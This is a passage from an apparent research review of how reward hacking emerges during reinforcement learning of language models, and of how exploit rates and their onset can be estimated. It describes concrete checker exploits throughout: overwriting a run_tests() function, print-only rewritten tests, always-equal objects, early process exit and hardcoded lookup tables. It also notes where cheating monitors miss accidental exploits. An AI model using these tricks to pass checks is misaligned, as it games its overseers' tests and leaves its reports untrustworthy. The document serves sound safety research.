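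In the same paper, Du and colleagues examined what training had changed inside a related model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to something a person can name. The features that grew stronger during training mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks, mathematical delimiters and the start of a new step. The reward required the correct answer inside a marked wrapper, and over 600 steps the share of outputs with a valid wrapper rose from 9.2 to 53.3 percent. Accuracy under the reward's own rule rose from 5.0 to 17.5 percent, but accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5 to 30.8 percent. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model putting answers it could already produce into the required format.

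Longer training modestly improved mathematical accuracy. After scores levelled off, the researchers trained the model for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. Accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, and nearly all outputs now had the wrapper. Du and colleagues call this a genuine reasoning gain, which it probably is, but the measurement is noisy. In the paper's earlier test, the 95 percent interval around a score of 27.5 percent ran from 20.3 to 36.1. The gain also doesn't show whether the model learned anything new, because a model can gain ten points by more reliably solving problems it used to solve occasionally.

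### How many failures show that a behaviour is absent

Every claim that training created a new ability rests on a base model that failed. The usual objection is that the researchers sampled it too little. If K independent attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/K)

at the 95 percent confidence level, a bound that Cai and colleagues derive for their own experiments. The table applies it to the sample sizes in this literature, and adds the chance that each would miss a behaviour with a true rate of 0.09 percent.

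| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of missing a 0.09 percent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 94% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 89% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 79% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 40% |

Even if a model fails 1,024 times on one prompt, the behaviour being tested for could still occur many times in a training run if it works on many prompts. The hypothesis that reinforcement learning sharpens old behaviour is meaningful only for feasible numbers of attempts, because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution given astronomically many attempts.

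### Evidence that training can go further

Cai and colleagues report the clearest gain at large k. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, their curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts each.

Some of the 226 newly solved problems are probably due to chance. If the base model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5 percent, it has a 28 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts, so a second set of attempts would have solved a few of them. But chance should also move problems from solved to unsolved, and the paper's totals imply that only 38 moved that way. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

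The harder objection to answer is that the model was not trained by reinforcement learning alone. Before each of the three rounds, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned it on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model, for problems at or beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve. Those solutions could have supplied the new methods. This would fit an earlier result from Yue and colleagues, whose distilled model, trained on a stronger model's written answers, beat its base model at every k.

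The comparison runs in Cai and colleagues' paper provide a counterexample without a teacher. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2 to 36.7 percent on AIME 2025 and from 23.3 to 36.7 percent on AIME 2024. For a LLaMA model of the same size, it cut pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6 to 55.4 percent. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the larger gain is about seven problems, but the contrast suggests that the average of −0.5 combines large gains and large losses.

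### A task the base model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, took the most care to ensure that the base model had no existing solution for reinforcement learning to sharpen. They built DELTA, a set of synthetic programming problems. One family is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a new programming syntax for it and wrote new puzzles, so that no solution could have appeared in the pretraining data. Their four-billion-parameter base model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

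If that test covered the family's 100 test puzzles, it produced 12,800 failures. Assuming the puzzles are about equally hard, the success rate was then below roughly 0.023 percent, a much tighter bound than 256 attempts on a single problem can give. Ordinary GRPO training, which used 768 rollouts per step and rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress.

The researchers then changed the reward to the fraction of tests each program passed and trained for about 100 steps. Programs improved, but fewer than 0.01 percent passed every test, and progress soon stopped. From that checkpoint, they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1 percent for about another 450 steps, then rose sharply until the model solved nearly the whole family.

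When plain policy gradient reinforces a rare success, it produces a curve with a long flat stretch and then a steep rise. Sun and colleagues' curve would therefore look much the same if the model had discovered the key strategy hundreds of steps before the jump, which they describe as the moment of discovery.

This experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that the starting model's samples set a fixed limit on what training can produce. It is still consistent with the rule that training can only reinforce what the policy samples. The base model could write programs that passed some of the tests, and partial credit reinforced those. The altered model then wrote programs that the base model almost never wrote, and a few of them passed every test. Each step was a form of sharpening, but later steps sharpened a distribution that earlier ones had changed.

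Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a prolonged training method by Liu, Diao and colleagues that extended what a model could do on puzzles made of letter shapes. The base model did poorly on those puzzles, which is weaker evidence of new behaviour than if it had never solved them. Sun and colleagues say they built DELTA because large, mixed training sets make it hard to tell why such gains happen.

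### Combining known skills

A model can also gain new behaviour by combining skills it already has, but results conflict on whether reinforcement learning teaches it to do so. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of small algebra problems in which each result feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when the earlier fine-tuning examples included two-part chains, but it brought no improvement when they included only single problems, even though the model had every skill it needed. The paper notes a tension with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose existing skills.

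Other studies have found evidence for each view. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69 percent accuracy on each, but almost always failed on problems that needed two together. Their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different kind of strategy. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) saw more transfer in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and found that trained models could solve larger puzzles with tree shapes absent from training.

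Models solve combined problems better after training on combined problems directly. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model reached 69.4 percent accuracy on three-part problems after training that included two-part problems, compared with 40.3 percent after training without them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

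The objection about sampling applies to most of these gains. A model with 40 percent accuracy before the improvement was already getting many answers right, and a tree shape missing from the training problems may still appear among the base model's answers. The negative result in *Select and Improve* is more informative about discovery, because the model had all the parts of the behaviour and training still did not lead it to combine them.

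### From correct answers to exploits

Training reinforces exploits as well as correct answers, but none of these experiments measured how models find loopholes, so applying their results to exploits is an inference. If reinforcement learning only sharpens behaviour the model already has, an exploit that the starting policy never samples will stay absent for the whole run, however large the loophole. This would explain why some runs never produced an exploit that the checker would have rewarded.

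The fall in large-k pass rates suggests that a model can lose the ability to solve problems that the base model solved once in a hundred attempts, as training concentrates on more common solutions. A rare exploit that the run has not yet discovered may also become less likely, particularly on prompts where genuine solutions are common. In that case, the run would be most likely to discover the exploit early, and less likely to do so after the first few hundred steps.

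The DELTA result suggests the opposite. Training shifts the policy's distribution, so learning one exploit can make another likely enough to be sampled. In the van task, for example, the three tests expect the answers one, three and two. If the checker gave a third of the reward for each test passed, a program that always returns two would earn a third. Adding a line that recognises the weights 4, 4 and 2 and returns one would earn two thirds, and a second line would complete the lookup table. Under the all-or-nothing checker, the first two programs earn nothing, so the policy has to write the whole table in a single attempt. Partial credit helped Sun and colleagues' model reach a genuine solution, but here it would also let the policy learn the exploit one step at a time.

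Learning one exploit can also make another more likely if both begin with the same step. Suppose a model with access to the test file opens it in 1 percent of rollouts, and rewrites the tests in one of every thousand rollouts where it opens the file. Rewriting then occurs once in 100,000 rollouts, so at 256 rollouts per step the first rewrite takes about 390 steps to appear on average. Now suppose the model learns to open the file routinely because copying the expected outputs into a lookup table earns reward. If the chance of rewriting after opening stays the same, the rate rises to one in a thousand, and the first rewrite appears after about four steps. These rates are invented, but the hundredfold increase depends only on how rarely the model opened the file at the start.

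The second exploit, rewriting the tests, still has to earn more reward than lookup tables to spread. This is impossible if the tables already earn full reward on every prompt. Rewriting the tests would spread on prompts where tables fail, for instance because there are too many tests to copy. A sequence of exploits therefore requires tasks on which the earlier exploit earns less than full reward.

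The composition studies make it uncertain how often a policy would put together such a sequence by itself. A coding model already knows how to open a file, edit it and run a program, but models in *OMEGA* and *Select and Improve* often failed to combine familiar skills without examples of the combination. Coding models have probably seen many such combinations in pretraining, which would make combining these skills easier for them than for models doing unfamiliar algebra.

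In one run, Du and colleagues trained a model heavily on a fixed set of mathematics problems. Its answers to those problems shrank from an average of 205 tokens to 9 because it learned to write only the final answer in its wrapper, and its reward stayed high. On problems outside the training set, it still wrote solutions of normal length. Du and colleagues classify this as reward hacking. They did not measure how often the base model wrote such bare answers, so the run cannot show whether training made an existing behaviour more common or developed a new one in stages.

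Whether reinforcement learning adds new behaviour or sharpens old affects which checkpoints a developer needs to sample to find exploits. Enough samples from the starting model can reveal candidates for the first exploit. An exploit that becomes reachable only through an earlier one would show up in samples from later checkpoints.

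## Estimates of exploit rates before an exploit becomes visible

A developer can look for exploits by direct sampling, which means drawing answers from a checkpoint, running them against the checker and inspecting the ones that pass. This works well for common exploits, but finding rare ones can require more answers than the training run will produce.

### What zero or one exploit can establish

If none of N independent samples contains an exploit, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the exploit rate is about 3/N for large N. The bound is 0.47 percent for 640 samples and 0.03 percent for 10,000. The first training run in *DeepSeek-R1* drew about 5.3 million rollouts, so an exploit with a rate of one in 5.3 million would appear once on average. Ruling out that rate before training, at the same confidence level, would take about 16 million samples without an exploit, three times as many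 as the run drew.

Observing a single exploit leaves its rate very uncertain. One exploit in 640 samples suggests a rate of 0.16 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.87 percent. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, 640 samples would contain an exploit only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were at the top, they would contain one or none only 2.5 percent of the time. The two ends differ by a factor of 220, so if takeover follows plain policy gradient, the predicted time to takeover is uncertain by a factor of about 200. If the growth rate is constant, the predicted time depends on the logarithm of the starting rate and is uncertain by a factor of only about two.

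Measuring a rate p to within 10 percent (one standard error) takes about 100/p samples, or roughly 110,000 for the LeetCode exploit that started at 0.09 percent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that measuring the rate of a one-in-a-billion event takes about 100 billion rollouts.

These limits also assume that every sample uses a freshly drawn prompt. If the exploit works on only one prompt in a hundred, 640 samples from ten prompts, with 64 answers to each, will miss it at least 90 percent of the time.

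### Importance sampling

Direct sampling wastes nearly all its effort on answers without an exploit. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the rare event is common, and then corrects for the change. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the standard identity. If p(x) is the probability of a text x under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the proposal, then

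Pr(event) = average over samples from q of [p(x)/q(x) × 1 if x shows the event, otherwise 0].

Each sample x is weighted by p(x)/q(x), so a text that the proposal q produces a thousand times as often as p does counts as a thousandth of a sample.

In the van task, suppose that one rollout in 10,000 begins by planning to match the known tests, and that 90 percent of those rollouts go on to write a working lookup table. Planned tables then appear in 0.009 percent of rollouts, so direct sampling would need about 11,000 rollouts to find one. The developer makes an altered copy of the model that begins with this plan half the time and otherwise continues exactly as the original would. A hundred samples from the copy contain about 45 planned tables. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 45 × 0.0002/100, or 0.009 percent.

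The method fails when the proposal rarely samples a common route to the event. Suppose the original model also writes unplanned tables at the end of ordinary reasoning in 0.09 percent of rollouts, but the altered copy does so in only one rollout in a million. A hundred samples from the copy will almost certainly contain none, so the estimate stays at 0.009 percent, when the true total is eleven times that. If an unplanned table did appear, its weight would be 900 and the estimate would jump to about 900 percent. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that their average over endless repetitions is correct, but almost any single estimate is far too low.

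Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and other methods on transformers with one to four layers. They estimated the probability that a particular token would become the model's top choice, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 model calls, too few to observe most of these events by direct sampling. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. However, only the input was random in these tests, and the model always chose its top token, whereas discovering an exploit depends on randomness in the model's own answers.

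### EleutherAI's test on coding exploits

Researchers at EleutherAI applied importance sampling to exploits of code checkers. They generated 1,200 programming problems covering 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own checker, vulnerable only to that exploit, and each prompt included a hint explaining the flaw. For example, one checker skipped all tests if the program contained a certain phrase. Another accepted any answer approved by a validation function that the program itself supplied. A separate, secure checker tested whether programs that passed had solved the problem.

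The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on 14 of the exploit types, saved checkpoints along the way, and measured its behaviour on 10 others. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, instead of reinforcement learning because it allowed more experiments and gave more predictable learning curves. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that exploits were also harder to elicit with reinforcement learning than the team had expected.

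The method assumes that a reasoning model usually thinks about an exploit before writing it. A good proposal should therefore supply the opening words of that reasoning, phrased as the model might plausibly have written them. To get these openings, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of GPT-OSS-20b, the donor model, on problems paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between. When they then let the donor reason, it often planned an exploit in wording close to the original model's. They gave the first few words of this reasoning to the model under study, let it finish the answer, and multiplied each success by the opening's probability under that model divided by its probability under the donor.

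For comparison, the researchers measured exploit rates directly, sampling 64 answers per problem at early checkpoints and three at later ones. The post reports about 20,000 generations in total, but also about 10,000 at the first checkpoint alone.

| Checkpoint | Exploit rate measured directly | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
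| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

EleutherAI reports that the estimates at early checkpoints were two to five orders of magnitude too low. The direct measurement at checkpoint 1 is uncertain because it is based on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but its uncertainty spans only about a thirtyfold range, which can't explain an estimate 100,000 times too low. The estimates were also unstable, because each early value typically depended on one to ten successful samples with very unequal weights. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose. Some estimates exceeded 100 percent, which is impossible, for a similar reason.

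The researchers then tried to predict from the first two or three checkpoints which exploits would eventually exceed 10 percent of answers. They fitted a line to each exploit type's estimates over training and used its slope as the score. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploit that emerged has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.90 at the earlier cutoff and 1.00 at the later one. With openings from a donor based on a different model, Qwen 3 8B, it was 0.63 and 0.82, and with openings written by Claude it was 0.27 and 0.52.

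The perfect score covers 16 cases. The exploit emerged in six and did not emerge in the other ten. Eight of those ten came from a control model trained on ordinary coding and mathematics data, which never learned to exploit anything. As EleutherAI acknowledges, the task was therefore mostly to distinguish a model trained on exploits from one trained on something else. A developer with one reinforcement learning run needs to know which exploits will emerge from the same training data, and only two of the 16 cases resemble that problem. The exploits used for training and testing also shared a format. The researchers chose the 10 percent threshold arbitrarily and tried no other.

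The published comparison also leaves out a simple alternative, the slope of the directly measured rate. That rate had already risen tenfold between checkpoints 1 and 6. Importance sampling would be most useful for the four exploit types that produced no exploits in direct samples before checkpoint 25. At that checkpoint, its estimate of their rate was 0.081 percent, close to the measured 0.099 percent. Its earlier estimates can't be checked because the direct samples contained no exploits.

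Supervised fine-tuning also skips discovery, the step that makes exploits hard to forecast. The model generalises from the examples of exploits it is given, so its exploit rate rises whether or not it ever samples a rewarded exploit. In reinforcement learning, the rate can start to trend upward only after the model has discovered an exploit, apart from chance drift and side effects of other updates.

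### Accidental exploits and deliberate ones

To find out why the early estimates were so low, EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind directly sampled exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no such word | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
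| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

At checkpoint 6, three of the four exploits came from reasoning that never mentioned an exploit. Four cases are too few to establish a proportion, but the same was true of 35 of 56 exploits at checkpoint 15. EleutherAI says the early exploits appear accidental, the result of harmless reasoning that happened to end in code the flawed checker accepted. Most early exploits arose without a plan, as the tables in the van task did. The donor's openings missed these exploits because they led the model to plan an exploit from the first words.

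Some loopholes are easier to trigger by accident than others. One of EleutherAI's checkers passed any test on which the program ran for more than 100 milliseconds, so a slow program could earn full reward even if the model didn't intend to exploit the checker. The researchers judged that this type and the hardcoding of expected outputs often resulted from poor code, and excluded both from their main analyses. The remaining eight types seemed to require deliberate use of the flaw, so it is more surprising when they appear without any exploit-related reasoning.

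Both kinds of exploit became more common during training, but at different speeds. If the shares in the table apply to the measured rates, exploits without the listed words rose about fourfold between checkpoints 15 and 44, from 0.28 to 1.1 percent of answers, while exploits with them rose more than thirtyfold, from 0.17 to 5.5 percent. Because the training examples were all exploits, this growth is weak evidence of which kind reinforcement learning would strengthen first. The word search is also crude, because a model can plan to return a leaked answer without using any of the listed words, or leave the plan out of its written reasoning.

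A monitor that reads the model's reasoning for signs of cheating could miss accidental exploits when they are rarest, because the model can produce them without planning to.

### General methods for rare behaviour

Several recent methods estimate rare behaviour without relying on a particular style of reasoning. Yang and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model to produce the rare behaviour more often, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method needed on average over 800 times less computation than direct sampling, including the computation used to train the copy. They tested it on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, mainly on the appearance of particular tokens. The copy learns from a smooth measure that rises as the model approaches the event. For a token, this can be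 its log-probability, but there is no obvious equivalent for a working exploit.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds the distributions it samples from by shifting the model's internal activity towards harmful output. Yang and colleagues report that this cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with probabilities near one in 10,000. However, the method needed examples of the event, which would be missing for an exploit nobody has seen.

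*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no proposal. It starts many answers from the original model and pauses them at set points. At each pause, it uses the model's internal activity to group partial answers that seem about equally likely to end in the event. It then copies answers in sparse groups and discards some from crowded ones. Each group keeps its total weight, so if a group's only partial answer has a weight of 0.01 and is split into ten copies, each copy carries 0.001. The weights of the finished answers that show the event add up to an estimate of its probability. This estimate is unbiased whatever signal guides the grouping, though a poor signal makes it noisier. The method could suit accidental exploits because it keeps ordinary reasoning in the sample, but the model's internal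 activity may give little warning of an accident.

Other methods break a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a million becomes six successive steps of one in ten, each easy to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this approach to the internal activity of small transformers. It reports that importance sampling over inputs often returns zero for the rarest events because it finds no examples. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) searches over prompts instead, and needs as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. Length provides natural intermediate steps. A checker that gives partial credit might provide them for exploits too, but an all-or-nothing checker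 would not.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from a small set of prompts. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. After a transformation, the highest of these probabilities rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they extend a line through the top ten to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and for requests about dangerous substances, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are in the small set. They also assume a fixed model, whereas every update in a training run changes the probabilities.

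No published work appears to have applied these methods to exploits in a reinforcement learning run. Even an accurate initial exploit rate would not be enough to predict the onset, because group size, learning rate and competition from genuine solutions also affect it. Deng and colleagues forecast onset in such runs with a median relative error of 11.3 percent, but they use reference runs instead of rare-event sampling.

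### Probing whether a model can predict the checker

Another approach tests whether the model can recognise an exploit, regardless of how often it exploits the checker. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) call this ability PRIME, after the title of their paper, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They used GRPO to train several open-weight models on programming problems, with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, stop the test process early, or add a file that changes how the tests run. The main results come from a Qwen2.5 coding model with 14 billion parameters.

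At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of problems with finished solutions. They asked whether each solution solves the problem, whether a limited checker would accept it, and whether there is a concrete mechanism by which it could pass while failing the task. Two other language models graded each reply from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of exploits in the set for which all three replies scored at least 4.

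Of the three abilities, correctness assessment crossed the researchers' threshold first, at about step 27, followed by prediction of the checker's verdict at step 47 and explanation of the mechanism at step 103. The researchers dated the onset of exploits to step 164, the first of two consecutive evaluations in which at least 25 percent of rollouts were exploits. The combined score passed 0.35 at about step 124, roughly 40 steps before onset.

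The score also distinguished between checkpoints that behaved similarly. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5 percent of rollouts were exploits, those with high scores had, 20 steps later, an average exploit rate of 37 percent, compared with 5 percent for those with low scores. At a score of about 0.55, onset was roughly 20 steps away, and at 0.15 it was more than 60 steps away.

These results are promising but incomplete evidence that the score can forecast exploits. Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing the trajectories and call it descriptive, though they report the same ordering for nearby thresholds. They do not state how many runs they averaged, and they describe no test of whether the score predicts onset in held-out runs. The relation between score and behaviour also differs between models. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score at the end of training, 0.82,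 but exploits made up 48 percent of its rollouts, compared with 65 percent for the Qwen model, which scored 0.78.

The questions may help the model by mentioning a limited checker and asking for a mechanism. A good reply therefore shows that the model can explain a loophole when prompted, which is easier than thinking of one unprompted. The graders also reward clear, specific assessments but have no test results to check them against.

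The score seems to predict an exploit's takeover better than its discovery. In an example that the paper follows through training, the model was already using the object that equals anything at step 40, long before the combined score passed 0.35, and its reasoning presented the trick as a correct solution. By step 140, the model acknowledged that the program did not solve the problem and submitted it because it would pass the tests. Across a fixed set of exploits, the share of reasoning that described them as correct fell from 82 percent at step 40 to 14 percent at step 200. The code looks deliberate from the start, even when the reasoning does not, so EleutherAI's word search would probably have counted some of these exploits as accidental.

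Beigi and colleagues also switched a copy of the model to the true reward at about step 180, when 40 percent of rollouts contained exploits. Exploits fell to 3 percent, but the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and exploits climbed back to 25 percent within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The high score during those 80 steps would have been a false alarm if a developer kept the true reward, though it accurately predicted the return of exploits under the flawed tests.

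## Experiments with planted exploits that models found

When researchers plant a loophole, they know what to count in every rollout, so they can track the exploit from its first appearance until it becomes dominant. The experiments use models with one to eight billion parameters. Training runs this small take between half an hour and a few hours, which makes it practical to change one condition at a time, although not every team repeated its runs.

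### A test function the model can overwrite

The LeetCode exploit with the 0.09 percent starting rate comes from an experiment published in December 2025, which Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In the original experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, on 992 medium or hard programming problems. The model wrote its programs without reasoning first. Before training, it could solve about 20 percent of the problems.

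The checker defines a function, run_tests(), containing the problem's tests. It then runs the model's program and calls the function. If the program defines its own function with the same name, Python keeps the newer definition, and the checker calls the model's version instead. The prompt names the function and says that it will evaluate the solution, but not that a program can replace it. Passing earns 3 points, and correct formatting earns another 0.5.

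Training ran for 200 steps, each with 16 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt. The researchers counted a rollout as an exploit if it passed its own version of run_tests() but failed the real tests. They defined onset as the step at which exploits outnumbered correct answers.

Before training, 0.09 percent of answers exploited the loophole or tried to. In all observed runs, the models began exploiting it regularly after about 80 to 100 steps. On held-out problems, the trained models used the exploit in 79 percent of answers. In another 14 percent, they solved the problem but still replaced the test function. The researchers varied the function's name in this evaluation, so the models had learned more than to write "run_tests". Some wrote an empty function, some printed results without checking them, and some wrote tests to match their own wrong answers. Models trained without the loophole almost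 never did any of this.

At this rate and batch size, nine out of ten runs should produce their first attempt within ten steps, but onset came at least 70 steps later. Most of the delay would then be amplification, the period when the policy already samples the exploit and earns reward for it, but too rarely for anyone to notice.

However, the 0.09 percent includes attempts that did not work as exploits. For example, a program can replace the tests with checks that its own solution fails, or replace the tests but also solve the problem. If only one attempt in ten was a working exploit, the first one would appear after 44 steps on average, about half the observed delay. The rate is also imprecise, because it may come from a single answer. The researchers evaluated models on 113 test problems with ten answers each, and one attempt in 1,130 answers is 0.09 percent. In that case, the 95 percent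 confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.5 percent.

The similar timing of the runs favors early discovery, because waiting times for a rare event vary widely. If amplification always takes the same number of steps, three runs with an expected wait of 44 steps for the first exploit would reach onset within 20 steps of one another only about 13 percent of the time. With an expected wait of five steps, they would do so more than 95 percent of the time. The evidence is thin, since the original experiment used only three seeds per condition. In their extension, with ten seeds and 400 steps, Wong and colleagues found that exploits took hold earlier in some runs than in others.

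Models can also learn to replace the test function more often when no exploit is rewarded. A program that solves the problem and also replaces the function earns full reward, so the update strengthens both behaviours. In another set of runs, the researchers used the real tests to identify every exploit and removed them all from the updates. Attempts to replace the function, which is the exploit's first step, still became more common, apparently because correct answers had reinforced them. Exploits rose from about zero to 0.9 percent of evaluation answers.

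The researchers also tried other prompts and loopholes, with one run each. When the prompt explained that run_tests() checks assertions and raises an error if any fails, the trained model used the exploit in only about 21 percent of answers. For two other loopholes, the prompt included an editable test function, and the untrained model already exploited these loopholes at measurable rates. In every variant, the model learned to exploit the checker within 200 steps. Deng and colleagues later reused the run_tests() loophole for SimHack.

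Wong and colleagues added two tasks with more ordinary exploits. In one, a patient asks a medical question and suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns full reward for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and half reward for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. In the other, the model writes biographies and can earn reward by inventing facts. The models learned these exploits gradually. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), which uses the medical task and the coding task, also reports that results varied across training runs. Language models often agree with users and invent facts, so discovering the exploits is probably trivial in both new tasks, and the coding task is more informative about rare exploits.

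### Attempts that fail before one works

*When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) shows the difference between an attempt and a working exploit most clearly. Wu and Tang used the same kind of loophole, rewards and number of rollouts per step, but trained Phi-4-mini (four billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (three billion). They chose these models because both predate the widespread use of RLVR, so earlier RLVR training was unlikely to have influenced the results.

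Both models tried to rewrite the test function in a large fraction of rollouts from the first step. Most attempts failed because the models wrote new tests with real assertions that their own solutions could not pass. Rewriting became less common over roughly the first ten steps, and until about step 25 the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They then began rewriting the tests again, this time with print statements instead of assertions, so the tests could not fail. This version became dominant. Wu and Tang saw the same three phases in both models across five seeds.

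At the end of training, Phi-4-mini exploited the loophole in 99.9 percent of test answers when it had access to the test function. Without that access, it solved 1.2 percent of the problems, compared with 15.2 percent for a copy trained without the loophole. Llama's exploit rate was 78.9 percent. Qwen3-4B reached 79.0 percent under the same protocol, which agrees with the December experiment.

Wu and Tang suggest that the model learned more about what would pass during its period of honest attempts, and that this made a better exploit possible. A simpler explanation is that the policy sampled both versions of the exploit from the start. Suppose that 30 percent of initial rollouts rewrite the tests with assertions and fail, while 0.5 percent rewrite them with print statements and pass. Suppose also that each update lowers the log-odds of the assertion version by 0.2 and raises those of the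 print version by 0.2. The share of rollouts that rewrite the tests then falls from about 30 percent to 9 percent by step 11, and by step 27 the print version alone makes up half of all rollouts. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the decline and return of rewriting without the model learning anything from its honest attempts. Counting print-based rewrites in the first ten steps would help to decide between the two explanations.

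Under either explanation, frequent attempts do not guarantee that a model finds the exploit early. A developer who counted only attempts would have seen the number fall for several steps and might have concluded that training was removing the behaviour.

Phi-4-mini and Llama reached the successful phase at about step 25, while Qwen3-4B took 80 to 100 steps in the December experiment. This order is consistent with how often the models tried to replace the tests at the start of training, since Qwen3-4B hardly ever did. But the models also differ in many other ways, so a cleaner test would vary the starting rate within one model.

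### Six hidden words with different starting rates

Prime Intellect planted an exploit that consisted of a single word. The researchers asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded stories that contained a chosen word. They trained the model separately for each of six words, for 100 steps of 128 rollouts. Checking for the word shows whether a story used the exploit, without anyone having to judge.

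Every published starting rate is a multiple of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers counted the words in 640 stories. The table includes the implied counts. Its last column is a prediction from the constant-growth law, under which the exploit's log-odds rise by the same amount at every step.

| Word | Initial rate | Implied count in 640 stories | Steps to half of stories | Constant-growth prediction |
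|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | more than 100 | 28 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2 | 45 | 25 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 44 | 23 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 11 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 535 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction uses only "midnight" and "forgotten" to set the growth rate. "Midnight" started with log-odds of −4.14 and took 18 steps to reach zero, which corresponds to half of all stories, so its log-odds rose by 0.230 per step. "Forgotten" started at −2.47 and took 11 steps, a rise of 0.224 per step. A rate of about 0.23 describes both words and predicts that the three rarer words would take 23 to 28 steps. "Ocean" and "copper" took almost twice as long as predicted. "Tuesday" took more than three times as long, since it had reached only 47.7 percent by step 100.

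In Prime Intellect's table, each halving of the starting rate added about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight" and about 25 between "midnight" and "Tuesday". This contradicts Prime Intellect's claim that the relation between starting rate and time is log-linear above about 1 percent and "flattens" below that. The only flat stretch is between "ocean" and "copper", whose starting rates may differ by a single story.

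The company attributes the extra time to an early "search" phase. If this means waiting for the first story with the word, it should have been short. At the measured rates, "Tuesday" would first appear after 5 or 6 steps on average, "copper" after 3 and "ocean" after 2. Most of the delay must have come afterwards, while training slowly reinforced a word that appeared in few stories.

Errors in the starting rates are unlikely to explain why the results don't fit the constant-growth law. For "ocean" to take 44 steps at a growth rate of 0.23, it would have to start at about 0.004 percent. At that rate, the chance of finding three or more examples in 640 stories is about three in a million.

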